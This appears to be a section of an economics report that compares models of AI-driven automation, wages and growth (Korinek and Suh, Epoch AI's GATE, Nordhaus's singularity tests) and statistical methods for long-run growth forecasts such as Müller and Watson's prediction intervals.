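In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, measured by the computing power a machine needs to do them. In their model, the maximum complexity that machines can handle grows exponentially at a constant rate. Machines can therefore eventually do every task if the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit, as the brain's finite computing capacity suggests. If there is no limit, or if society reserves some tasks for people, such as judging court cases, some work always remains for people.

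The simulation sets σ to 0.5 and starts with machines doing 61% of the tasks and labor receiving 66% of income. Unlike in Jones and Tonetti's model, people choose how much to save.

| Scenario | Tasks left for people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | shrink by 1% a year, never reach zero | rise forever |
| Baseline AGI | none after 20 years | rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
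| Aggressive AGI | none after 5 years | collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | shrink quickly at first, then slowly | collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Output grows by about 2% a year in the business-as-usual run and eventually by 18% a year in both AGI runs. As output growth accelerates, the wage collapses by 64%, from 1.40 in the model's units to 0.50, the same as a unit of capital earns.

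Wages reach that floor well before machines can do everything, as in Korinek and Suh's small economy with fixed capital. With the starting capital stock, the threshold is reached when machines can do 82% of tasks, compared with 50% in the small economy. In the aggressive run, people still do about 16% of the tasks when wages collapse. In the bout-of-automation run, capital later catches up and labor becomes scarce again, so wages recover.

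*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* summarizes the four runs for a wider audience and identifies the distribution of task complexity as the main difference between them.

This 2024 summary also stresses the speed of AI progress. In the baseline AGI run, people lose about two percentage points of all tasks a year from the start, compared with 0.4 points in the business-as-usual run. Speed and boundedness both differ between the runs, so comparing the runs does not show how much boundedness matters by itself.

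To isolate the effect of bounded complexity, suppose complexity is bounded but automation starts at the business-as-usual speed. Full automation takes 100 years. After 20 years, people do 31% of the tasks, compared with 32% if complexity is unbounded. After 50 years, they do 20%, compared with 24%. Whether complexity is bounded hardly matters for the first few decades, just as the last tasks hardly matter in Jones and Tonetti's simulations.

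The most important input is the date of full automation, which Korinek and Suh do not derive. They take their figures of 5 and 20 years from a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. Their results are wage forecasts conditional on his range being right.

### How saving changes the path

The 18% growth depends on saving. After full automation, a unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, and people respond to this high return by saving 56% of output. With the same technology, output would grow by 1% a year if they invested only 22%, roughly what it takes to keep the initial capital stock from shrinking.

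Korinek and Suh also prove bounds on wages that hold however people trade off present and future consumption, within a broad class of preferences. Wages are lowest if the capital stock never grows, and highest if it adjusts immediately whenever automation advances. The bounds below are for the baseline AGI scenario with their parameters, as percentages of the starting wage.

| Year | Capital never grows | Capital adjusts immediately |
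|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 162% |
| 10 | 43% | 306% |
| 15 | 36% | 1,014% |
| 20 | 36% | 36% |

Given the premises, the limit for wages is certain, but the path towards it is very uncertain. By year 15, wages could be anywhere from a third of today's to ten times today's, depending on how quickly people can build machines. The upper and lower bounds meet at full automation, because from then on a worker competes with a machine at every task.

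A small change in the premises can also reverse the limit. When Korinek and Suh add a factor in fixed supply, such as minerals, that receives 10% of income, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about ten years instead of rising forever. Labor stops being scarce after 25 years, and growth eventually stops. Conversely, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything, if society reserves enough jobs for people.

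With the draft's parameters and unbounded complexity, wages grow forever as long as θ is below 18% a year. When θ is between 9% and 18%, wages grow more slowly than output, so the labor share must converge to zero. One of the draft's theorems incorrectly gives a limit of one for this range.

### From investment to automation

*GATE* (2025), a model by the research organization Epoch AI, starts one step earlier, with the spending that produces AI. Investment in chips and in hardware and software research produces "effective compute", computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do and how many digital workers are available for each. Automation then raises output, part of which goes back into investment.

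Three inputs control automation: the fraction of tasks automated at the start, the effective compute needed to train AI that can do everything, and the "FLOP gap". The gap is the number of tenfold increases in compute between the point where automation takes off and the point where it is complete. Epoch AI sets the starting fraction so that the model reproduces the share of world output that goes to computing today.

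Between those two points, every tenfold increase in compute automates the same number of tasks. If the points are six orders of magnitude apart, each tenfold increase automates a sixth of the tasks that people did at the start. The transition then takes six years if effective compute grows tenfold every year, and about 20 years if it doubles every year. Every run ends in full automation unless something stops compute from growing, such as a physical limit on chip efficiency.

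A fictional planner with perfect foresight chooses investment to make people as well off as possible over time. Users can make this more realistic by giving the planner several possible relationships between compute and automation, each with a probability. The planner then rules out any that events contradict. This uncertainty tends to lower or delay investment.

*GATE* simulates world output, consumption, investment, the largest AI training run and the fraction of tasks automated. It does not include wages or prices, so it cannot forecast labor's share directly. A forecaster could use its automation path as θ in a model that includes wages, after checking that both models use the same σ and list of tasks.

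Epoch AI offers the model as a tool for exploring scenarios, so the range of results depends on the inputs a user chooses. Users can set the inputs to their median, 5th-percentile or 95th-percentile values. The resulting runs don't form a 90% prediction interval, because if five inputs are independent, the chance that all of them are at or below their 5th percentile is about one in 3 million. A user can get such an interval by drawing many combinations of inputs at random, running the model for each one, and taking the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results.

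Leaving out shortages of training data probably makes automation in the model too fast, while leaving out AI's contribution to research outside AI probably makes growth too slow. Epoch AI left out that contribution partly because including it can produce infinite consumption, which the method for solving the model can't easily handle. The absence of an explosion in the results is therefore not evidence against one.

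### The three models compared

| | Jones and Tonetti | Korinek and Suh | *GATE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives automation | Ideas from research | A frontier that advances at a fixed rate | Effective compute from investment |
| Investment in capital | Fixed at 20% of output | Households choose | A planner chooses |
| Research that higher output speeds up | All research | None in the four main runs | Research on chips and AI software |
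| Premise that decides the limit | Machines' ability at the hardest tasks | Whether complexity is bounded | Whether compute reaches the level for full automation |
| When the runs part | After about 75 years at the historical pace | At once, because their speeds differ | Depends on the inputs |
| Growth | 2.5% in 2075, or 9.6% in 2040 if machines improve like computers | About 2% a year, or 18% in the long run with AGI | Depends on the inputs |
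| Labor's share | Included | Included | Not included |

The growth rates in the table depend on different assumptions. The 18% follows if machines can do everything, and the 2.5% follows if automation continues much as before. A forecaster who wants to combine them needs a probability for each condition, which none of the three models supplies.

### Signs of a bad simulation

Some faults are visible without access to the code:

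- The end state is an assumption, but the author presents it as a finding. If a model sets full automation for year 20, the collapse of wages by year 20 tells us nothing about when machines will be able to do everything. Look for the input that sets the date and ask where it came from.
- Investment stays at a fixed share of output while the return on capital changes greatly. In Korinek and Suh's economy, this can make the difference between 1% growth and 18%. Jones and Tonetti's fixed 20% is reasonable while growth stays near 2%, but much less so in the runs that explode.
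- There is only one run, or there are several runs without probabilities. A fast and a slow scenario are not the ends of a prediction interval unless someone has estimated how likely the outcome is to fall between them.
- Several premises change at once, so the reader can't tell which one is responsible for the difference.
- The first simulated years have already passed and do not match what happened.
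- Small changes in the inputs reverse the limit, and the author reports the limit anyway. For Φ near one, the path over the next few decades is the more reliable result.

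## Checking the forecast against past and present data

A simulated path can fail because a premise is false or because it gets the speed wrong. A forecaster can check for both faults before the target year by studying how earlier forecasts based on limits turned out and by testing whether the economy now behaves as it must if it is heading toward a given limit.

### Earlier forecasts based on limits

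In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty predicted that capital would grow much larger relative to income during this century. He relied on a limit result he calls the second fundamental law of capitalism. If an economy saves a constant fraction s of its income and grows at a rate g, its ratio of capital to income tends to s/g. With s at 12% and growth at 3%, capital ends up worth four years of income. If growth halves, the limit doubles to eight years. Piketty expected growth to slow and the return on capital not to fall much, so capital's share of income would rise too.

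The algebra is correct, but Krusell and Smith (2014), in *Is Piketty's "Second Law of Capitalism" Fundamental?*, object to the premise about saving. Piketty's s is net saving, which excludes what is spent replacing worn-out capital. If growth stops and net saving stays positive, capital keeps growing, and replacing worn-out capital takes up more and more of output. Gross saving, which includes replacement, then has to approach 100% of output. The textbook model instead holds gross saving constant as a share of output.

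The table compares the two premises using Krusell and Smith's example, in which 5% of capital wears out each year and gross saving is 26% of output when growth is 3%.

| Growth per year | Limit of capital/net income, net saving constant | Gross saving this requires | Limit of capital/net income, gross saving constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.9 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 1.5% | 7.8 | 36% | 5.0 |
| 0.5% | 23 | 59% | 6.2 |
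| 0 | no limit | 100% | 7.0 |

Krusell and Smith also ran a model in which households choose how much to save. When yearly growth fell from about 2.8% to zero, the capital-output ratio rose by only a third, and the richest 1% owned 21% of wealth before and after.

Equitable Growth's *Department of "Huh?!"* objected that an early version of their argument assumed too high a depreciation rate, 10% a year. Econbrowser's *Educating Brad DeLong* (2014) answered that the conclusion follows for any positive depreciation rate. That is true in the limit of zero growth, but at positive growth rates the size of the depreciation rate matters. When growth halves from 3% to 1.5% and gross saving stays at 26%, the capital-income ratio rises by 17% if depreciation is 10% a year, by 29% if it is 5%, and by 50% if it is 2%.

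The ratio is a poor test of whether Piketty's premise or the textbook's is right. If growth drops from 3% to 1.5% overnight, the ratio after ten years is 4.5 on Piketty's premise and 4.4 on the textbook's, and after 20 years it is 5.1 and 4.7. Net saving distinguishes the premises sooner. After ten years, it is still 11.6% of net income on Piketty's premise but 9.7% on the textbook's.

Krusell and Smith therefore looked at saving. In the United States, net saving and growth both fell gradually after 1950, and by 2013 net saving had been close to zero for about five years. This is strong evidence against a constant positive net saving rate, although it comes from one country over six decades. Across rich countries between 1970 and 2010, they see no systematic relationship between net saving and growth.

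Piketty's forecast runs to the end of the century, so its outcome is still open. His theorem is sound, but its premise about saving already looks wrong for the United States. The speed he forecasts would be a problem even if the premise held, because slower growth raises the limit but also lengthens the time needed to reach it.

In 1930 John Maynard Keynes imagined that people a hundred years later would be up to eight times better off and work perhaps 15 hours a week. He was reasoning from a limit, in which people have finite needs and so prefer more leisure to more goods once they are rich enough. Working hours have fallen more slowly than he expected.

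Keynes forecast income well. Growth of 2% a year makes Americans about seven times richer in 2030 than in 1930, despite major wars and a large increase in population, which he had assumed would not happen. He was much less accurate about working hours. Hours had to fall by about 1.2% a year to get from the 48-hour week common in his day to 15 hours in a century. A full-time week is still around 40 hours, which implies a fall of about 0.2% a year. At that pace the 15-hour week is some 500 years away.

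In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) sees no sign that people no longer want more goods or leisure. Even so, a 40-hour week in 2026 can't refute the claim that hours eventually go to zero, which Bond and Kremens prove for their model. The failed assumption was that people would take so much of their new wealth as free time within a century.

A forecast can also come true for the wrong reasons. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of computer science and economics, wrote that computers would be able to do anything a person can do "in our time". He expected productivity to keep rising without speeding up much, and he expected labor to get almost all of the gain. Productivity growth did not accelerate sharply, and capital's share of income was no higher in 2000 than in 1975. But computers still could not do everything a person can do, so those decades did not test his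 view of what would happen once they could. Nordhaus thinks productivity would have accelerated greatly if computers had reached that point.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus defines a singularity as a time when growth rises above 20% a year. His model has two inputs, labor and "information capital" (such as computers and software), with an elasticity of substitution above one between them. Information capital improves at a constant rate and substitutes easily for labor, so its share of income rises towards 100%, and the economy increasingly consists of information capital producing more information capital. Each improvement then raises the growth rate permanently. In a run with an elasticity of 1.25 and improvement of 10% a year, growth exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years. Wages also grow ever faster, although labor's share of income goes to zero.

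An economy on this path should show certain signs well before growth reaches 20%. Nordhaus listed seven tests for such signs in 2015. Nordhaus (2017) dropped some and added others in a revision. Nordhaus (2021) is the journal version, and both have the same title. The table combines the tests from 2015 and 2017, which use US data ending between 2012 and 2015.

| Variable | What a singularity requires | What the data showed | Verdict and time to threshold |
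|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labor | Above one | Close to one | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rising to 100% | Up about 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive; around 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Price of capital relative to wages | Falling ever faster | Fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s, 0.5% in 2000–12 | Negative |
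| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Fell slowly from 1960 to 2012 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising to 100% | Rising from a low level | Positive; over 100 years |
| Wage growth | Rising | 2.0% a year in the 1990s, 1.1% in 2000–13 | Negative |
| Consumer spending | Moving to goods that get cheaper | Moving slightly away from them | Negative |
| Productivity outside information technology | Speeding up, if statistics miss better computers | No broad increase | Negative |

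The consumer-spending test is for rapid growth rather than a true singularity, because even if consumers moved all their spending to the fastest-improving goods, the growth rate would rise only to the rate at which those goods improve.

The date of 2100 comes from extending the trend in capital's share of income in a straight line. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% when that share passes 80%. Rising 0.47 percentage points a year from about 40%, the share would take 85 years to reach that level. Jones and Tonetti's later figures for private business, 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023, give a slightly slower rise of 0.4 points a year and a date around 2120. Nordhaus calls such projections primitive and warns that housing or measurement errors may explain much of the rise in capital's share.

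We can measure information capital by adding information-processing equipment to intellectual property such as software and research. Together they made up 4.6% of private capital in 1960 and 10.1% in 2012. If this share keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will take about another 140 years to reach 80%.

Measurement errors could hide an acceleration in growth. Nordhaus argued in 2015 that businesses buy about three quarters of all information technology, and that any benefit to them appears in the output of their own industries. Consumers' purchases come to about 2.5% of GDP. If statisticians understated productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year, they would understate total growth by 0.25 points (10% of 2.5%), a quarter of measured productivity growth since 2000. Nordhaus gave the figure as 0.025 points, which is too small by a factor of ten.

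More recent evidence also makes the measurement problem look larger. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) estimates that official figures understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the country. The gap could reach 2 percentage points by 2028, enough to hide a doubling of growth. If most of the missing income is profit, the statistics also understate capital's share.

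Readers drew different conclusions from the same results. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Failed Singularity Model* stressed that four of six predictions had the wrong sign. In the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter took Nordhaus to put the chance of a singularity before 2100 at no more than about 10%, while another suggested a figure under 50%. The second commenter also objected that the tests use a small amount of short-term data and a model with strong assumptions.

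That last objection matters because Nordhaus's model contains only one route to a singularity. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth explodes with σ at 0.3 once machines can do every task. An elasticity below one would rule out Nordhaus's route but not theirs. His negative results are therefore better evidence that growth was not taking off in 2015 than that it will never take off.

### Why different limits fit the same data

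The rise in capital's share, one of the two positive tests, could have had other causes. With an elasticity of 1.25 and effective capital outgrowing labor by 10% a year, the ratio of capital's share to labor's rises by 2% a year. Starting from 40%, capital's share gains about half a point in the first year, which matches the rise Nordhaus measured.

The task model with σ at 0.3 produces the same half point if machines improve by 3.5% a year and the automation rate θ rises from 1.7% to 2.4%. The table shows capital's share under both explanations.

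| Years from now | Elasticity of 1.25 | σ = 0.3, faster automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 45% | 44% |
| 20 | 50% | 46% |
| 50 | 64% | 49% |
| Limit | 100% | 50% |

A gap of one point after a decade is too small to distinguish the two explanations. Their predictions take 20 years or more to differ by more than the usual disputes over measurement. Jones and Tonetti's three income paths are even harder to tell apart, since they stay close together for about 75 years.

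Growth statistics would reveal a sudden takeoff almost at once, but they are nearly useless for checking a slow one. Suppose annual growth has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, with each year independent of the last. We would then need 64 years of data to distinguish a permanent increase of half a point from ordinary variation, at the usual standard of two standard errors. An increase of three points would take only two years to detect.

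A passed test should change a forecaster's mind more when the same result was less likely under the other limits. If a result has a 90% chance under one limit and an 80% chance under another, and both limits seemed equally likely beforehand, observing it raises the first limit's probability from 50% to only 53%. Seven independent results of this kind would raise it to 70%, but Nordhaus's tests are not independent. For instance, wage growth follows from output per worker and labor's share, so someone who has already checked those two learns nothing new from wages.

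### Signs that could separate the limits sooner

The most informative variables are those that change fast or bear directly on a disputed premise. Computing changes fast enough that a decade of data can distinguish an elasticity of 1.25 from one of 0.3. If a product starts with 2% of spending and its price falls by 10% a year relative to everything else, its share after ten years is 2.6% at the higher elasticity and 1.0% at the lower.

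The evidence so far is mixed. Nordhaus found that consumers' spending on computers followed almost exactly the path from 2.0% to 2.6% in the decade after 2000. But in Jones's data, the share of US income paid for information technology fell over roughly the same period while computers multiplied. Neither share measures the elasticity alone, because people also kept finding new uses for computers, which raises spending whatever the elasticity is.

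If computing is still getting cheaper, a sustained rise in information technology's share of income would be evidence against the view that bottlenecks will hold AI back. It would mean that computing had become a better substitute for other inputs, or that it was spreading to new tasks faster than its price was falling. The forecaster has to check the price because a shortage of chips would also raise the share.

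#### From code to finished software

Software development shows a bottleneck directly. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), downloads did not rise correspondingly. Besides writing code, a release requires deciding what to build, reviewing and testing.

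These numbers don't prove that σ is low. Under the ceiling formula for finite improvements, 180% more coding yields about 30% more releases in all three rows below.

| Coding's share of costs | σ | Releases if coding rises tenfold | Releases if coding is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.3 | +34% | +35% |
| One third | 0.56 | +52% | +68% |
| One quarter | 1 | +78% | no limit |

Today's figures are consistent with both a hard ceiling of 35% and no ceiling. A tenfold rise in coding would clearly distinguish the rows, and an accurate figure for coding's share of costs would do so sooner. The calculation assumes that all coding activity produces useful code and that all releases are equally valuable. If AI leads developers to write more code that nobody needs, the 30% is weaker evidence of a bottleneck.

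#### Machines that build machines

Stanford economist Philip Trammell proposes measuring whether capital is becoming able to reproduce itself without labor, an idea he discussed on a podcast by the research organization Forethought. He reasons in his essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* that if labor were no longer a bottleneck, capital could sustain growth by itself and better technology would make growth speed up, whereas growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady.

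One way to construct such a measure is to trace the full cost of new machines, buildings and software back through their suppliers and ask what fraction goes to labor. Suppose the fraction that goes to capital is constant, the workforce does not grow, and productivity in making capital goods rises by 1% a year. In the long run, the capital stock then grows at 1% divided by labor's fraction:

| Capital's fraction of the cost of new capital | Long-run growth of the capital stock |
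|---|---|
| 40% | 1.7% |
| 70% | 3.3% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 95% | 20% |
| 100% | keeps speeding up |

Much of the change comes at the end, so a fraction of 40% or even 70% is compatible with every limit. How fast labor's fraction falls is more useful. A fraction that starts at 60% reaches 10% in 90 years if it shrinks by 2% a year, and in 18 years if it shrinks by 10% a year. This measure could also give a warning when labor's share of total income does not, because factories might become able to build machines without people while consumers still pay for human teachers and waiters.

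*AI industrial takeoff* uses government tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast the economy's capital could reproduce itself once machines had replaced all labor. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* gives that paper's main result as a doubling roughly every year. At the A_K of 43% derived earlier from Jones and Tonetti's data, capital would double in a little under two years if people reinvested everything. Both figures are conditional on full automation, so neither shows whether the economy is getting closer to it.

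#### Research that speeds up research

Growth can also explode through research. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, this happens when Φ, their index of increasing returns, is one or more. Cunningham and co-authors estimated in September 2026 that research feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves.

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still greatly amplify an initial improvement. If each round of improvement is 90% as large as the one before, the total eventually approaches ten times the first improvement. If each round is 10% larger than the one before, the total grows without limit. After five rounds, the total is 4.1 times the first improvement in the first case and 6.1 times in the second. After ten rounds, it is 6.5 and 15.9 times. The difference could become visible within several years if a round takes a few months, as it might for software, but it could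 take decades if a round requires new chip factories.

The loop may also strengthen quickly as machines take over the research tasks that people still do. A forecaster should therefore treat the September 2026 estimate as valid only for that date and look for a new one each year. If the estimates keep rising towards 1, the loop could become self-sustaining well before GDP shows any acceleration.

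## Long-run forecasts from statistics alone

Economists can also forecast growth over the next 25 to 100 years without any theory of automation. They assume that growth will keep varying as it has in the past, including its slow swings, and calculate a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability, such as 90%. If a theory's simulated path has income per person growing by 2.2% a year for 50 years, we can use the interval to check whether that growth would be unusual if AI changed nothing.

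These forecasts are of average growth over the whole period, in which booms and recessions largely cancel out. But a small error in average growth produces a large error in forecast income. One extra percentage point of growth a year makes income 65% higher after 50 years.

### Two half-centuries of evidence

A hundred years of data contain only two 50-year spans that don't overlap. Suppose growth averaged 1.8% in the first and 2.2% in the second. If we knew nothing else, the standard formula for predicting a third average from two would give a 90% interval from −0.2% to 4.2%. Counting overlapping spans adds little, because 1901–1950 and 1902–1951 share 49 of their 50 years.

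To get a narrower interval, a forecaster has to assume something about how annual growth adds up over decades. The simplest assumption is that growth varies independently from year to year around a constant mean. The following example and the later conversions of growth rates into income levels are this report's own. Suppose annual growth has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, and we want to forecast the next 50 years from 100 years of data.

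The future average will differ from the true mean by chance, with a variance of 2.5²/50 = 0.125. Our estimate of the mean, the average of the past 100 years, has its own sampling error, with a variance of 2.5²/100 = 0.0625. The two variances sum to 0.1875, which gives a standard error of 0.43 points. A 90% interval is 1.645 standard errors either side, or about ±0.7 points. Treating the estimated mean as exact would narrow it to ±0.6.

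If the mean itself also moves up or down at random, typically by 0.1 points a year, the steps accumulate over 50 years and add about 0.17 to the variance of the average. This widens the interval to about ±1.0. The table shows the same calculation for other horizons. Its last two columns give the factor by which income could end up above or below the central forecast.

| Horizon | Average growth, constant mean | Average growth, drifting mean | Income, constant mean | Income, drifting mean |
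|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | ±0.9 | ±1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50 years | ±0.7 | ±1.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 100 years | ±0.6 | ±1.1 | 1.8 | 3.1 |

If the central forecast is growth of 2% a year, income after 50 years is 2.7 times today's. The interval runs from 1.9 to 3.9 times if mean growth is constant and from about 1.7 to 4.5 times if it drifts. Drift barely widens the interval over 25 years but widens it much more over a century.

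The intervals in the columns for a drifting mean are still too narrow, because they keep the same error in estimating the mean. If the mean drifts, growth a century ago is a poor guide to the mean today, so a forecaster has to rely more on recent years, which makes the estimate less precise. Even with the best possible weighting of past years, the 50-year interval would be about ±1.2 rather than ±1.0.

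We also cannot easily check whether the mean drifts. The averages of the two half-centuries would typically differ by about 0.5 points if the mean were constant and by about 0.8 points if it drifted, and we observe only one such difference. Many published intervals are too narrow because they leave out drift, the error in the estimated mean, or both.

### Keeping only the slow movements

Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, allow for drift without having to decide how much of it there is. They use quarterly US data from 1947 to 2014 and forecast averages over the next 10 to 75 years. The method has four steps:

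1. Reduce the 68 years of growth rates to 13 numbers: the plain average and 12 weighted averages whose weights follow slow waves. The first wave compares the early half of the sample with the late half, the next compares the middle with the two ends, and so on. Together they keep swings that take longer than about 11 years and discard the business cycle, which can be misleading about the long run.
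2. Describe how long changes in growth last with a single number, d. At d = 0, changes soon pass and the mean is constant. At d = 1, growth wanders and has no fixed mean to return to. If d is negative, growth tends to make up for past shortfalls, so income moves back towards its old trend.
3. Treat all values of d from −0.4 to 1 as equally likely beforehand, update these probabilities with the 12 weighted averages, and average the forecasts over d.
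4. Widen the intervals. A 90% interval from step 3 is correct on average across values of d, but if the true d is an unfavorable one, it may contain the outcome only 81% of the time. Müller and Watson therefore enlarge it until it has at least a 90% chance of containing the outcome under every pattern in a wider class, which includes a slowly drifting mean hidden by noisy yearly growth.

For US income per person, the data favor low persistence, but not conclusively. Values of d from −0.4 to 0.2 all fit reasonably well. At values above 0.6, the observed growth is about 20 times less likely than at d = 0. The resulting 90% intervals for average growth are as follows.

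| Horizon | After step 3 | After widening | Income as a multiple of its starting level, after widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.3% to 3.7% | 0.3% to 3.7% | 1.0 to 1.4 |
| 25 years | 0.7% to 3.0% | −0.3% to 3.0% | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| 50 years | 0.8% to 2.8% | −0.6% to 2.9% | 0.7 to 4.3 |
| 75 years | 0.9% to 2.7% | −0.9% to 3.2% | 0.5 to 11 |

Widening the range mostly lowers its bottom end. Growth was slow in the last decade of the sample, and if growth is more persistent than it appears, the slowdown could last. The upper end, which matters more for theories of automation, hardly changes until the 75-year horizon.

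The interval also depends on how far back the data go. When Müller and Watson start in 1901 instead of 1947, the 50-year interval from step 3 widens from 0.8–2.8% to 0.4–3.6%, because the economy was far more volatile before the Second World War. The forecaster has to judge whether the coming decades will look more like the whole period or only the calmer part of it.

Two errors in a forecast can also cancel each other out. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic projections for the US Congress, published an 80% interval for growth over 75 years that nearly matches the 1.3% to 2.5% from step 3. The office treated its estimated mean and volatility as exact, which makes an interval too narrow, but it also ignored the tendency of growth to make up for shortfalls, and that omission makes the interval too wide.

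#### How well the intervals have worked

Müller and Watson imagine a forecaster in 1946 who uses data since 1901 to predict average growth over the next 46 years, assuming a constant mean. The 67% interval is 0.1% to 3.7%, which contains the actual average of 2.1%. But the interval is more than three times as wide as the volatility of the following decades would have justified. Their method doesn't allow for a change in volatility this large.

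Assuming a constant mean can cause larger errors with other variables. Müller and Watson used a year of daily interest rates on US Treasury bills to predict the average rate over the following half-year, and repeated this across six decades of data. The 90% intervals that assumed a constant mean contained the actual average only 24% of the time. The intervals from step 3 contained it 73% of the time, and the widened intervals 85%.

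In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2024) ran a similar test on about 150 years of yearly data for ten variables, including income per person in 17 countries. For each year, they estimated six models from earlier data only and counted how often the later average fell inside a 68% interval. One of the six was Müller and Watson's method without the final widening.

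For variables such as growth in income per person, that method was reasonably reliable at horizons of 10 and 25 years. A much simpler model, which predicts each year's growth from the previous year's growth, was also reasonably reliable at those horizons. None of the six models was reliable at 50 years.

The 50-year result is a reason for caution, but we can't use it to determine which method is best. For income per person, each country has 53 test periods of 50 years, the first from 1919 to 1968 and the last from 1971 to 2020, but no more than two can be chosen without overlap. Many of the countries also went through the same depression and the same war, so the forecast failures across countries are not independent.

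### Borrowing evidence from other countries

Countries tend to grow together, so the 226 half-centuries in a century of growth across 113 countries provide much less information than 226 independent observations would. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, jointly model income per person in 113 countries, using data from 1900 to 2017 where they exist. In their model, the growth of two countries over 50 years has an average correlation of 0.59. At that correlation, 113 equally volatile countries provide no more information about their common average growth than 1.7 independent countries would.

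The model divides each country's income into a global factor, which has closely followed the average of rich countries, and the country's gap from that factor. The global factor's growth rate drifts around a long-run mean and takes between 50 and 150 years to close half of any departure from it. Countries' gaps also close slowly, with a typical half-life of 233 years and one of about 410 years for the United States. Some groups of countries, such as the fast-growing Asian economies, have gaps that move together in the model.

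Modeling countries jointly rules out some absurd forecasts. When Müller and colleagues forecast South Korea's income from its own history alone, its rapid growth continues, and its income per person in 100 years is more than six times that of the United States. In the joint model, no rich country can be expected to pull away from the others indefinitely.

The joint forecast gives a 67% probability that growth in the United States will average between 0.6% and 2.7% a year over 50 years, and the same probability that it will average between 0.7% and 2.6% over 100 years. For the world, the 100-year interval is 1.1% to 3.0%. The 90% intervals for single countries over 50 years are typically about five percentage points wide.

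Much of this width comes from an assumption about the size of the slow swings in global growth, which 118 years of data barely help to estimate. Müller and colleagues chose a plausible range for that size beforehand, and the data left it almost unchanged. The table shows how the 100-year forecast for the global factor changes when they scale that range down or up.

| Assumed size of slow swings | Median growth | 67% interval |
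|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 2.0% | 1.3% to 2.6% |
| Baseline | 1.9% | 0.9% to 2.7% |
| 1.5 times the baseline | 1.8% | 0.5% to 2.9% |

The same difficulty appeared in the worked example, where a drift of 0.1 points a year mattered a lot over a century but was almost undetectable in the data. Adding countries doesn't solve it, because the swings are common to all of them.

Müller and colleagues also tested the model on the past. They estimated it with data up to 1977 and predicted where each country would stand relative to the global factor 20 years later. With well-calibrated forecasts, about 25% of the countries would have ended up in the lowest quarter of their predicted ranges, but 57% did, so the model had been too optimistic about countries catching up. Forecasts from 1987 and 1997 did better.

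The figures above come from the working paper. The published version, *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2022), again finds that pooling countries gives narrower intervals than using each country alone, and that uncertainty over 100 years remains very large.

### Experts and the cost of carbon

Climate economists need long-run forecasts of income to estimate the social cost of carbon, the present value of the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Part of each ton stays in the air for a very long time, so the forecasts have to extend up to several centuries. Income affects how much energy people use, how much carbon they emit, and how well they can afford to cut emissions or adapt to a warmer climate.

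According to Müller and colleagues, the first US government estimate used five growth scenarios based on judgment. Without probabilities for the scenarios, economists can't calculate a weighted average of the damage. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies recommended Müller and Watson's approach for the growth forecasts. Müller and colleagues designed their 113-country model partly for this purpose. A climate economist can draw thousands of joint income paths from the model, calculate the damage on each, and average the results.

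Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, compared statistical forecasts of economic growth through 2100 with forecasts from growth experts. Their main estimate is that world income per person will grow by 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. They report that both approaches give substantially more uncertainty than studies of climate change had assumed.

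If the distribution is bell-shaped, a standard deviation of 1.1 points implies a 90% interval for growth of 0.3% to 3.9% a year. World income per person in 2100 would be between 1.3 and 34 times its 2010 level, with a median of 6.6. The average is higher, at 10.8 times, because the very rich outcomes raise it. Using only the median path therefore understates average income, and probably average emissions as well. The effect on the cost of carbon is less clear, since economists usually give a dollar of damage less weight when the people who suffer it are richer.

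The joint model of 113 countries gives a similar spread. Its 67% interval for world growth over 100 years is 1.1% to 3.0%, which implies a standard deviation of about one percentage point. This agreement is reassuring about the rough size of the uncertainty, but it is not independent confirmation, because experts know the same history that the statisticians put into their models, and both may expect the future to resemble it.

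### How large a break a theory needs

The central weakness of all these methods is that no economy in the data was fully automated. Müller and Watson's method can handle the kinds of gradual change and occasional break that have occurred since the war, but they acknowledge that any method would fail if a large enough break came after the sample ends. Including more countries doesn't help, because the long periods of very fast growth in the joint data occurred mainly in poorer countries that were catching up with richer ones, none of which was fully automated.

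The intervals are therefore conditional on growth continuing to behave as it did in the past. If there is a one in five chance that full automation will push growth above the range, a 90% interval that is correct without automation has only a 72% chance of containing the outcome.

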